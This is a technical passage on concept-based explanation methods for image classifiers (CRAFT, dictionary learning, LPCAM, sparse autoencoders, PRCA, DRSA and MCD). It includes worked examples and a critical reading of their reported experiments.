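*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a fuller method. It starts with all the images the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes random crops of these images and enlarges them to the network's input size. An older method, ACE, cut out segments and filled the surroundings with a constant value, which can create artefacts. Crops are less likely to do this because many networks are trained on them.

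The network processes each crop up to a chosen layer, and CRAFT averages the feature maps over the crop, so the matrix A has one row per crop. NMF then gives the directions and how strongly each crop contains each one. People interpret a direction by looking at the crops with the highest values for it. For "chain saw", the directions seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

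Fel and colleagues say they pool because ICE works location by location and would treat grass at the bottom of an image as a different concept from grass at the top. The factorisation alone wouldn't cause this, because NMF ignores the order of the rows and gives two locations with the same activation vector the same values. The problem arises only if the network encodes grass differently in the two places.

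A direction in a late layer may mix several concepts, because layers closer to a classifier's output represent images of the same class more similarly. CRAFT splits an unclear direction into sub-concepts by taking the 10% of crops with the highest values for it and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. This step can be applied recursively.

**Importance.** To find out which directions matter to the class, CRAFT multiplies each direction's value by a random number M_q between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the resulting logit Y. The total Sobol index of direction q is

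S_q = E[ Var(Y | all M except M_q) ] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when the values of all the other directions are fixed. An unused direction gets 0.

The index handles saturation, unlike a gradient. In the earlier example with the logit min(1, h₁ + h₂) and activations (1, 1), each channel's direction has a total Sobol index of 0.6. The two add up to 1.2 because each index includes the interaction between the directions, so Sobol indices are not shares of the logit.

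The indices also have no sign. With a linear head, a direction that contributes c_q to the logit has the index c_q² / Σ c². Contributions of 6, 2 and −4 give 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29, so the third direction, which lowers the score, ranks second and appears to support the class.

CRAFT can also produce a heatmap of where a direction is present in an image. It does this by applying an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to the direction's value, as if that value were an output of the network. This requires the gradient of the least-squares solution with respect to the activations, which Fel and colleagues get by differentiating the conditions that the solution must satisfy. One ImageNet network labelled an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap didn't explain the error, but CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, both common in photos of people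 shovelling.

As in PCA-Grad-CAM, the maps don't add up to the class's heatmap unless someone first weights them by each direction's effect on the score.

### What people could do with CRAFT's explanations

Fel and colleagues tested usefulness with an existing benchmark. Over three sessions, participants study images with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predict the network's output for new images. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

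| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky task uses a biased classifier, and CRAFT made the bias easy to find. Accuracy over the three sessions ranged from 91% to 97% with CRAFT and from 56% to 66% without explanations. Showing concepts without heatmaps gave only slightly higher accuracy than Grad-CAM, so most of the gain came from showing both what the network detected and where.

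CRAFT only barely beat plain pixel gradients on the leaves, which untrained people find hard to tell apart. On the foxes, where the network fails in complicated ways, none of the methods did better than giving people no explanation, and CRAFT did worse. Separating the reasons for a prediction helps people a great deal when there is one clear bias to discover, but the other two tasks give little support for a more general claim.

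A second experiment tested the recursion with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople, all volunteers. They took an odd-one-out test like the one by Graziani and colleagues, picking from five crops the one that belonged to a different concept of the same class. The experts' accuracy rose from 70.2% with concepts to 74.8% with sub-concepts, which could be chance (p = 0.18), and the laypeople's rose from 61.1% to 67.0% (p = 0.043).

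The participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two suited it better. In both groups of participants, about three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sub-concept is a selection of similar crops from the larger concept, and participants would probably prefer any sensibly chosen subset.

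Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF may have several solutions and that their algorithm finds only a local optimum, though they saw little variation between runs. They also point out that people still have to decide what a group of crops represents, and may see what they hope to see.

### Finding directions and scoring them

Much of the same team later put these methods into one framework, dictionary learning, in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023). Each method finds directions by learning a small set of vectors, the dictionary, that can be used to rebuild the data. K-means, PCA and NMF all minimise the same squared error and differ only in their constraints.

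The comparison below uses the last layer of a ResNet-50 and averages over 10 ImageNet classes. Error is the relative size of what the directions do not reconstruct. Instability is a cosine-based distance between matched directions from different subsets of 1,000 images.

| Method | Constraint | Error | Zero values in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One direction per activation | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
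| PCA | Perpendicular directions | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | No negative values | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

K-means uses cluster centres as directions and assigns each crop to one cluster, so a crop with both a head and a leg counts as only one of them. PCA is mathematically guaranteed to have the smallest error, but its directions change a lot between subsets. One likely reason is that components of nearly equal size can rotate into each other. NMF's error is close to PCA's and its directions are much steadier, so Fel and colleagues consider it the best compromise.

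Pixel attribution methods, which measure how the output depends on each pixel, can also score the directions. The same formulas then measure how the output depends on each value u_q when the head receives the rebuilt activations. In this setting, TCAV is the plain gradient, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices. Fel and colleagues add seven more methods, including integrated gradients, occlusion (setting one value to zero) and gradient times input.

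When the head is linear, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages over random masks) provably reach the best possible result on three tests adapted from pixels to directions. Concept deletion removes directions in order of importance and records how fast the logit falls. Concept insertion adds them to an empty representation. μFidelity removes random groups of directions and checks whether the drop in the logit correlates with their importance scores.

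With a linear head, removing direction q lowers the logit by its contribution, u_q (w·d_q), no matter which other directions are present. Sorting the directions by contribution therefore gives the steepest curve, and all four methods sort them this way. Any other method that produces the same order is also optimal for the deletion and insertion tests.

TCAV's gradient, w·d_q, doesn't qualify in general because it ignores how much of the direction the image contains. Sobol indices can fail because they have no sign. With contributions of 6, 2 and −4, and no bias, the logit is 4. Deleting the directions in the optimal order changes the logit to −2, −4 and then 0, while deleting them in the order of their Sobol indices changes it to −2, 2 and then 0. The two orders agree if all the contributions are positive.

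The theorems apply to the layer just before the linear output, to a given dictionary and to rebuilt activations. They don't establish whether the dictionary is right. Both factorisations of the dog's ear and snout satisfy the conditions, and each gets an optimal ranking of its own components. The tests also don't cover what NMF fails to rebuild, which was a sizeable part of the activations in the ResNet-50 experiment. That remainder can contribute to the real logit, like the residual in Interpretable Basis Decomposition.

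Fel and colleagues found that both the directions and the importance scores improved towards the end of ResNet-50, where the head is linear. This is in tension with CRAFT's recursion, which goes back to earlier layers because concepts have merged by the late ones. Finer parts are easier to separate in those earlier layers, but the optimality results no longer apply there.

Scoring directions image by image shows how often each one matters. The texture of the peel was the most important direction in about 90% of lemon images. When it was instead a pile of round, yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. A single class score would not show this difference.

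### Prototypes that cover the whole object

Clustering has also been used to train segmentation models without hand-drawn object outlines. Such training often starts from CAM heatmaps, which tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a sheep's head. In *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, Chen and Sun (2023) argue that the class weights cause this, because training favours features that distinguish a class from similar classes. For birds, eight of the ten channels with the largest class weights were also among the ten most active at the head, but only two were among the ten most active at the tail.

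LPCAM replaces CAM's weights with prototypes. It uses CAM to divide the locations in a class's training images into object and background, then groups each set by k-means into 12 clusters for PASCAL VOC or 20 for COCO. Object clusters become object prototypes if the classifier gives their centres a probability above 0.9 for the class, and background clusters become context prototypes if that probability is low enough. The heatmap value at each location is its average cosine similarity to the object prototypes minus its average similarity to the context prototypes, passed through a ReLU.

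Although LPCAM starts with many prototypes, its map uses only one direction. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so the averages can be taken before the dot product:

L_ij = ReLU( d·a_ij / ‖a_ij‖ ), with d = mean object prototype − mean context prototype

The prototypes in this formula have length 1. As in Grad-CAM++, the extra vectors only rotate the direction. LPCAM also divides by the length of the activation vector, which makes weakly activated parts brighter. In an example from Chen and Sun, a bird's tail gets 0.27 of the head's value under CAM and 0.83 under LPCAM. The two parts therefore have similar colours in the LPCAM map, which makes it better for segmentation but more entangled as an explanation.

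The segmentation gains are real. Mean intersection over union (mIoU), the usual measure of overlap with the true outlines, developed as follows on PASCAL VOC:

| Heatmap | mIoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 48.8 | 65.0 | 65.2 |
| LPCAM, object prototypes only | 52.1 | 61.3 | 76.6 |
| LPCAM | 54.9 | 64.9 | 77.2 |

Recall rises by 12 points and precision barely changes, so most of the added area belongs to the object. After refinement with IRN, a segmentation model trained on the results scored 68.6 instead of 63.5 on the validation images. The improvement was smaller with the strongest refinement methods. With AMN, for example, the score rose from 69.5 to 70.1.

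Chen and Sun's selection rule is some evidence that the classifier uses the added regions. Each prototype comes from locations where CAM was already positive, and the classifier recognises the class from the prototype alone, so the regions probably contribute something. But the network has a pooled linear head, so CAM before its ReLU already gives each location's exact contribution. If the tail contributes 27% as much as the head, a value of 83% overstates its contribution threefold. The extra brightness comes from the change of direction and the rescaling.

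On some images LPCAM also highlighted the railroad under a train and the keyboard in front of a monitor. Chen and Sun attribute this to how often these things appear together. For segmentation this is an error, but as Draelos and Carin argued, a classifier may rely on the rails, and a railroad cluster passes LPCAM's selection only if the classifier labels it as a train. Activations over the rails may also contain information about the train above them, since each deep location depends on a large part of the image. Masking the rails and measuring the logit would help distinguish these two explanations, but segmentation scores can't.

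### Sparse autoencoders

The methods above use a handful of directions for each class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns one large dictionary for all classes, usually with more directions than the layer has channels. The idea is that a network may represent more features than it has channels, as long as only a few occur in any one place.

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector a and computes a list of non-negative values z, most of which are zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions:

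a ≈ Σ_q z_q d_q

One common type, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Like NMF, an SAE describes each activation as a sum of parts, but its encoder computes the values in one step and its directions may contain negative entries. An SAE can be trained on small batches, which makes very large datasets practical. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs in *Archetypal SAE* on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, usually with five times as many directions as channels, or 10,240 directions for a layer with 2048 channels.

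This freedom makes the result depend heavily on chance. Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE four times on the same data with different random seeds, matched the directions across runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched directions. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical. The figures below are for DINOv2, a transformer, with dictionaries of 2,000 directions. R² is the percentage of the activations' variance that the dictionary explains.

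| Method | R² | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.93 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.93 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants that accept negative values. They are stable but reconstruct the activations much less accurately at this level of sparsity. Fel and colleagues interpret an average similarity of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the directions survive a new run and the rest are replaced. However, the average would also be about 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. In either case, an explanation can change with the seed. The second most important direction for "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another, where the best match had a similarity of 0.58.

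The archetypal SAE requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Using every activation would take too much computation, so Fel and colleagues first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centres. The relaxed version, in the last row of the table, lets each direction deviate slightly from the average. It is nearly as stable as the NMF variants and reconstructs the activations as well as the TopK SAE.

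Some of this stability may come from the setup. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, without any randomness. If the runs use the same centres, they start from the same point, so it is less surprising that they produce similar dictionaries.

Stable directions can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues ran two further tests. In one, they found the dictionary direction most similar to each class's weight vector and averaged these similarities over all classes. With about 32,000 directions, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.62 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on ConvNeXt, another CNN, while the TopK SAE scored 0.31 and 0.17.

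This is a doubtful measure of how well a dictionary separates reasons. Suppose a class has the weights (1, 1) because it depends equally on ears and snouts. A dictionary with separate directions for the two, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would score only 0.71. Adding the entangled direction (1, 1) would raise the score to 1. A high score means that the dictionary contains a direction close to the class direction, which CAM already provides.

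In the other, more relevant test, Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of collages. Each image showed four objects from a set of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They trained dictionaries with one direction per object on the pooled activations and checked whether they could tell from a single direction's value if an object was present.

On ResNet activations, the archetypal SAE was right 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the TopK SAE and 83% for both semi-NMF and PCA. The lower figures are less impressive than they sound, because if every object appears equally often, always answering "absent" would be right in 56% of cases with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The archetypal SAE clearly separates whole objects better in this setting, where the number of directions is known in advance. The collages don't cover the harder case of parts of one object, which overlap and occur together.

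## Subspaces chosen by their relevance to the class

NMF, clustering and sparse autoencoders find directions first, and their effect on the logit is computed in a second step. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, by Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, combines the two steps by searching for subspaces that are highly relevant to the class.

If perpendicular subspaces together fill the layer, their relevances add up to the layer's whole relevance, whichever subspaces we choose. But how well they separate the reasons for the prediction depends on the choice. In the experiments, one well-chosen direction ranked the patches of an image about as well as the whole layer did. Four chosen subspaces gave more distinct maps than four random ones, although part of the measured gain from splitting comes from the test itself.

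### The relevance of a subspace

The context vector c has one entry per channel, describing how the logit responds to that channel at one location. The relevance of the location is a·c. The simplest choice for c is the gradient, which makes a·c the value that HiResCAM plots.

To divide a·c among subspaces, pick perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span subspace k and write them as the columns of a matrix U_k. The product U_kᵀa then lists the coordinates of the activation vector in that subspace. If the subspaces are perpendicular to each other and together fill the layer, their coordinates rebuild the activation vector exactly:

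a = Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ a

We can therefore insert an extra layer that computes the coordinates and converts them back, and the network's output stays the same. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the coordinates in subspace k is U_kᵀc. Multiplying it by the coordinates themselves gives the relevance of the subspace:

R_k = (U_kᵀa)·(U_kᵀc)

Because the matrices U_kU_kᵀ add up to the identity, the relevances add up to the total:

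Σ_k R_k = aᵀ(Σ_k U_kU_kᵀ)c = a·c

This property, called conservation, allows some of the R_k to be negative. If c is a positive multiple of a, every R_k is a squared length times a positive number, so none is negative.

The part of c that lies in subspace k is c_k = U_kU_kᵀc. Then R_k = a·c_k, and the parts c_k add up to c. A subspace's relevance at a location is therefore a dot product with one vector, even if the subspace has a hundred dimensions, and choosing subspaces amounts to choosing how to split c. Interpretable Basis Decomposition splits the class weights similarly, using named concepts.

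It follows that a single location never needs more than one direction to account for its relevance. For the direction u = c/‖c‖,

(u·a)(u·c) = a·c

and nothing is left for the other directions. If c is the same everywhere, as with a pooled linear head, this direction accounts for every image of the class.

A fixed direction can fail to capture the full relevance only if c changes direction between images or locations. This happens for the clocks with the logit max(h₁, h₂). For the dial clock, a = (4, 1) and c = (1, 0), and the only directions with a relevance of exactly 4 lie along (1, 0) and (4, 1). For the digital clock, a = (1, 4) and c = (0, 1), and the only ones lie along (0, 1) and (1, 4), so no single direction captures the full relevance for both clocks.

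### LRP and Shapley values as sources of c

The gradient is a poor context vector for a saturated or noisy head, so Chormai and colleagues mostly use two other attribution methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit and works backwards through the network. At every layer, it divides the relevance of each unit m among that unit's inputs j in proportion to what they contributed:

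R_j = Σ_m ( a_j w_jm / Σ_i a_i w_im ) R_m

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. Biases can absorb some relevance as it passes back through the layers. At the chosen layer, the context vector is c_j = R_j / a_j for active channels and 0 for the rest, so a·c again equals the location's relevance.

A variant called LRP-γ multiplies each positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing a unit's relevance among its inputs. Suppose the contributions are 3 and −1 and the unit's relevance is 2. The plain rule gives 3 and −1, while γ = 0.5 gives about 2.57 and −0.57. Both pairs sum to 2, but less relevance cancels in the second.

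The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is an input's average effect on the output when the inputs are added one at a time in every possible order. This is similar to deleting the two saturated channels in both orders in the earlier example. The number of orders is enormous for a real layer, so Chormai and colleagues sample them and treat each feature map as one input. They then divide each feature map's Shapley value by the map's total activation to get c_j. The context vector is therefore the same at every location of an image, as in XGrad-CAM.

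They chose the two methods after a patch-flipping test of undivided heatmaps on ImageNet. The test removes square patches from the image, most relevant first, and fills the holes from their surroundings. It then measures the area under the curve of the logit as patches are removed, where a lower area is better. On VGG-16 with the TorchVision weights, gradient times input scored 7.08, integrated gradients 6.18, LRP 5.78 and the Shapley value 4.91, compared with 8.32 for a random order. LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas the computation for the Shapley value grows with the number of inputs and sampled orders.

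Chormai and colleagues apply the attribution method a second time, from each R_k to the pixels, to draw component maps at the resolution of the image. With LRP, this means keeping only the relevance that passes through subspace k, and the component maps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap at every pixel. With Shapley values and integrated gradients, the second step uses an approximation that preserves the total but not the value at each pixel.

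### PRCA: the most relevant direction

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the d-dimensional subspace with the highest average relevance:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc)], where UᵀU = I

For a single direction u, this is E[(u·a)(u·c)] = uᵀE[acᵀ]u. Transposing the matrix in the middle doesn't change the value, so we can replace it with half of the symmetric matrix

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

The solution is the d eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues, and the average relevance along each is half its eigenvalue. If c equals a, the method reduces to PCA without subtracting the mean. PCA ranks a direction by the size of the activations along it, while PRCA also requires the logit to depend on those activations.

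One sample is enough to show how it behaves. Let a = (4, 3) and c = (1, 0), so the total relevance is 4. Then

Σ = [8 3; 3 0]

with eigenvalues 9 and −1. The best direction lies along (3, 1), or about (0.95, 0.32) at length 1. Its relevance is 4.5, which is more than the total, and the perpendicular direction has −0.5.

The logit in this sample doesn't respond to the second channel, yet PRCA's direction includes it. For any single sample, PRCA's direction lies halfway between a and c, with a relevance of (a·c + ‖a‖‖c‖)/2. In this sample, the direction of c would have accounted for exactly 4. PRCA therefore finds the direction with the most positive relevance, not the one that best accounts for the score, and leaves evidence against the class in the remainder.

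With a pooled linear head, the gradient gives every image the same c, which is proportional to the class weights w. Σ is then proportional to mwᵀ + wmᵀ, where m is the average activation vector. This matrix has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so PRCA finds at most one direction with positive average relevance, whatever the network has learned.

In trained networks, a single direction can have much more relevance than the full space. On VGG-16 with LRP, the first PRCA direction had an average relevance of 13.63, compared with 11.47 for the full space, so the rest of the space must have about −2.2. With Shapley values, the first PRCA direction had 44.69 and the full space had 17.22, which leaves about −27 for the rest. The first PCA direction had only 1.81 with LRP.

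Chormai and colleagues then used patch-flipping to check how well a heatmap from one direction ranks the patches. They ran the check on 50 ImageNet classes for two sets of VGG-16 weights and for NFNet-F0, a more recent CNN, and on seven scene classes for ResNet-18. For each class, they collected activation and context vectors at 20 random locations in each of 500 training images, and they tested on separate images.

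| Network and source of c | Full space | One PRCA direction | One PCA direction | One random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.97 | 5.36 | 7.92 | 9.28 |
| VGG-16 (NetDissect), LRP | 4.98 | 4.91 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.84 | 6.64 | 5.46 |
| ResNet-18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.89 | 4.81 |
| VGG-16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.30 | 5.75 | 6.07 | 8.82 |
| VGG-16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 4.98 | 5.56 | 5.85 | 8.06 |

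A single chosen direction ranks patches nearly as well as the full space. On the TorchVision VGG-16 with LRP, it did better than the layer's full 512-dimensional space. It did slightly worse on NFNet-F0 and ResNet-18, by less than the reported errors of 0.10 and 0.42. With Shapley values, it was more clearly worse.

Chormai and colleagues suggest that the full space contains inhibitory signals that hide mildly relevant features, and that keeping only the most relevant direction removes these signals. This is plausible for VGG-16 with LRP. With Shapley values, however, the direction's relevance is more than twice the total, so the remainder cancels much of it, and the ranking gets worse.

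The result is also weaker evidence about Grad-CAM than it seems. A PRCA map multiplies two projections, u·a and u·c, while a Grad-CAM map has only one. Although u is fixed for the class, c can vary with the image and location. Patch-flipping also depends only on how the map ranks the patches, so it can't show whether the map adds up to the logit or separates the reasons for it.

The first PRCA direction seems to be harder to manipulate than the rest of the layer. Imperceptible changes to an image can make its heatmap look like that of an unrelated image without changing the prediction. Chormai and colleagues made such changes to 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers. On average, the part of each altered heatmap that came from the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the original heatmap than to the false one. As they added more PRCA directions, the false heatmap reappeared. They tested only one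 class and one network, so this is a proof of concept.

### DRSA: several relevant subspaces

PRCA finds one subspace, and its directions don't have to correspond to separate reasons. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the whole layer into K perpendicular subspaces, each meant to capture a different part of the evidence.

For every sampled activation vector n and subspace k, it computes the relevance R_kn and sets negative values to zero. It then combines the values with two generalised means:

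maximise M^½ over k of ( M² over n of max(0, R_kn) )

where M^p raises the values to the power p, averages them and takes the p-th root of the result.

The mean over samples uses p = 2, which gives extra weight to high values. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 2.83, while 2 and 2 give 2, so a subspace scores higher if it is highly relevant for some samples than if it is moderately relevant for all of them. The mean over subspaces uses p = ½, which gives extra weight to low values. Relevances of 4 and 0 give 1, while 2 and 2 give 2, so a division scores poorly if one subspace has all the relevance.

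The earlier linear head, which adds an ear channel and a snout channel, shows the difference from PRCA. The activation vectors at the two locations are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and c = (1, 1) at both.

| Division | Ear location | Snout location | DRSA objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 0) / along (0, 1) | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 | 2.83 |
| Along (1, 1) / along (1, −1) | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 1 |

PRCA returns (1, 1), which accounts for the whole score but mixes the two reasons. DRSA selects the division into ears and snouts. Both divisions conserve the total of 4 at each location. DRSA can distinguish them because the activations differ between the locations, even though c does not.

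Chormai and colleagues search for the best division iteratively because no closed formula gives it. They start from a random orthogonal matrix split into K blocks. At each of 5,000 steps, they change the matrix a little in the direction that raises the objective, then make it orthogonal again with U ← U(UᵀU)^(−½). Because the search can get stuck in a local optimum, they run it three times per class and keep the best result. This takes about 10 minutes for a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels and an hour for an NFNet layer with 1,536.

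With four subspaces of 128 dimensions each, the LRP heatmap for "basketball" on VGG-16 splits into maps of the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

The objective ignores negative relevance, so it doesn't penalise a split into large parts that cancel. In the heartbeat example, a = (6, 5) and c = (1, −1), so the logit is 1. Splitting by channel gives relevances of 6 and −5, for which the objective is 1.5. Two positive parts would also have to add up to 1, so the objective could be at most 0.5. On this sample, DRSA would therefore display a disturbance that has no effect on the logit. LRP-γ makes this less likely by shrinking large cancelling relevances before DRSA uses them, but doesn't rule it out.

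### Testing several maps at once

To test four component maps together, Chormai and colleagues changed the patch-flipping procedure. At each step, they took the next patches from each map and removed all of them. The table gives the results for K = 4. For the column "Chosen by activation", they ran DRSA with a in place of c, so the network's response did not influence the subspaces.

| Network and source of c | Not split | Random | Chosen by activation | DRSA |
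|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.97 | 4.07 | 3.20 | 2.81 |
| VGG-16 (NetDissect), LRP | 4.98 | 3.47 | 2.80 | 2.53 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.75 | 3.39 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| ResNet-18, LRP | 3.60 | 3.23 | 2.40 | 2.16 |
| VGG-16 (TorchVision), Shapley | 5.54 | 2.96 | 2.76 | 2.52 |
| VGG-16 (NetDissect), Shapley | 5.20 | 2.78 | 2.64 | 2.45 |

Some of the drop from 5.97 to 2.81 comes from using four maps instead of one, regardless of which subspaces they represent. When the maps select different patches, each step can remove up to four times as many patches as with one map, so the logit falls faster even if the division into subspaces is meaningless. Random subspaces achieve 60% of the improvement on the TorchVision VGG-16 with LRP, and 85% with Shapley values.

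A fair comparison uses divisions with the same number of subspaces. On the TorchVision VGG-16 with LRP, DRSA scores 2.81 and random subspaces score 4.07. Choosing subspaces by relevance instead of activation improves the score from 3.20 to 2.81, about twice the reported error of 0.20. On NFNet-F0 it makes no difference, and in the other settings the gain is between 0.19 and 0.27. With LRP, most of DRSA's advantage over random subspaces therefore comes from looking for distinct patterns in the activations. With Shapley values, the total advantage is smaller, and slightly more than half of it comes from using the network's response.

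On ResNet-18, the concept vectors of Interpretable Basis Decomposition scored 2.57. DRSA scored better without using any labels, though the difference is about as large as the reported error of 0.40.

Chormai and colleagues also measured, without removing any patches, how much the maps overlap. Their separability score adds up the highest component value at each patch and subtracts the total of the strongest component. Two maps (4, 0) and (0, 4) score 8 − 4 = 4, while two identical maps (2, 2) score 0. On the TorchVision VGG-16 with LRP, DRSA scored 7.24, subspaces chosen by activation 5.03 and random ones 2.16. On NFNet-F0, where patch-flipping found no difference, DRSA still scored 1.94 against 1.13. Large values of opposite sign can inflate this score too.

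The supplement repeats the comparison with four subspaces at three layers of VGG-16 (Conv3_3, Conv4_3 and Conv5_3), and with 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces at Conv4_3. DRSA generally did better than the activation-only version at all three layers and in most of the configurations with different numbers of subspaces, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular setting. The experiment doesn't establish how many subspaces are right for a class.

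All these tests measure whether the maps highlight different places. Chormai and colleagues justify this by noting that the visual patterns behind a CNN's prediction usually lie in different parts of the image. That holds for a ball and a face, but a zebra's stripes and shape occupy the same pixels. A division that separated stripes from shape perfectly would therefore score poorly on these tests, while one that cut the animal into left and right halves could score well.

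### Watermarks on cartons and patterns on butterflies

A known flaw in VGG-16 provides a test with a definite answer. Many ImageNet photos of cartons carry a watermark of Chinese characters, and the network learned to treat the watermark as evidence for "carton". Chormai and colleagues ran DRSA on this class with four subspaces. In the heatmaps, one subspace, S4, responded strongly to the watermark.

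They labelled another 100 carton images by hand, 42 of which had a watermark, and used the relevance of S4 to detect the watermark. The AUROC was 0.909, so an image with a watermark scored higher than one without it in about 91% of pairs. SpRAy, an older method that clusters whole heatmaps, reached 0.842 with its best cluster. S4 clearly tracks the watermark, but 100 images are too few to be sure how large the gap between the two methods is.

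They then corrected the carton logit by subtracting only the amount by which S4's relevance exceeded its average for carton images, because S4 also contained other evidence, much of it negative. To test the correction, they added watermarks to a quarter of the images of crates, envelopes, packets and safes, which lowered the network's accuracy on this five-class task from about 82% to 76%. The correction raised accuracy by 3.6 points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points but requires someone to isolate the watermark and paste it into training images.

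This is stronger evidence for separation than patch-flipping, because the reason for the prediction was known beforehand and removing its subspace had the expected effect. It also shows that the separation was incomplete, since S4 held more than the watermark. A person still had to recognise from the maps what S4 represented.

In another case, they divided an NFNet-F0 layer into eight subspaces for six classes of butterflies together. They counted a subspace as specific to a class if more than a quarter of the class's images passed a threshold that only 15% of all the butterfly images passed. This gave ten matches, ranging from one subspace for the sulphur butterfly to three for the cabbage butterfly.

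Two of the eight subspaces matched more than one class. One responded to yellow surfaces and matched both the ringlet and the sulphur. The other responded to white dots and matched both the monarch and the admiral. The monarch also had a subspace for its orange and black wing texture, and the admiral had one for its orange pattern. Analyzing each class separately would not have directly revealed that the classes share these features. The number of subspaces per class depends on the thresholds and on the choice of eight subspaces, so it isn't a count of the reasons the network uses.

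### MCD: subspaces from clusters

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff also represent concepts as subspaces but do not require the subspaces to be perpendicular. They argue that nothing in training makes the features of related concepts, such as the parts of one animal, perpendicular.

MCD starts with sparse subspace clustering, which rebuilds each activation vector from as few of the others as possible. If the vectors lie in several subspaces, those needed to rebuild a given vector tend to come from its own subspace, so the method can group vectors that rebuild each other. Unlike k-means, it doesn't depend on how close the vectors are. PCA then finds the main directions of each group, and an estimate of the group's dimension determines how many to keep. One more subspace contains everything perpendicular to all the concept subspaces.

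If the subspaces don't overlap, every activation vector splits in exactly one way into parts a = a₁ + a₂ + …, with one part in each subspace. For a pooled linear head with class weights w, the relevance of concept k is a_k·w, where a_k is its part of the pooled activations. These relevances add up to the logit minus its bias, a property Vielhaben and colleagues call completeness. Applying the same formula at each location gives component maps that add up to CAM.

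If a = (2, 1) and w = (3, 2), the total is a · w = 8. How we divide it between a head concept along (1, 0) and a fur concept along (0.6, 0.8) depends on how we treat the overlap between the two directions.

| Method | Head | Fur |
|---|---|---|
| MCD, directions left as they are | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Made perpendicular, starting with head | 6 | 2 |
| Made perpendicular, starting with fur | 1.2 | 6.8 |

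Making the directions perpendicular one after the other assigns everything two concepts share to the first. This helps to explain one of MCD's main results. Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 trained with an improved procedure. They removed the image regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant concept. Accuracy kept falling with MCD's own concepts, but with perpendicular ones it fell after the first removal and then levelled off, because one concept covered the whole object. On a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, but the perpendicular versions didn't.

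They conclude that the perpendicular constraint is unsuitable for separating related features. The experiment supports this for PCA and for subspaces made perpendicular in sequence, starting with the concept that covers most of w. It doesn't show whether the conclusion holds for DRSA, which also uses perpendicular subspaces but optimises them all together and favours a balanced division.

MCD also measures how much of the class weights the concepts cover. If w⊥ is the part of w perpendicular to all of them, the completeness score is

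η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² / ‖w‖²

To reach η = 0.5, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts, while PCA needed 146.7 single directions. Vielhaben and colleagues present this as a 30-fold gain in conciseness. But an MCD concept has 44.2 dimensions on average, so 4.8 of them cover roughly 210 dimensions, a larger space than PCA needed. MCD is still useful because it gives the reader fewer maps.

A score of 0.5 also leaves half the squared length of w outside the named concepts. As with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, the remainder's share of the logit depends on the image. In an example with a police van, the remainder lowered the logit, and most of the positive evidence came from two concepts for the van's windows and markings.

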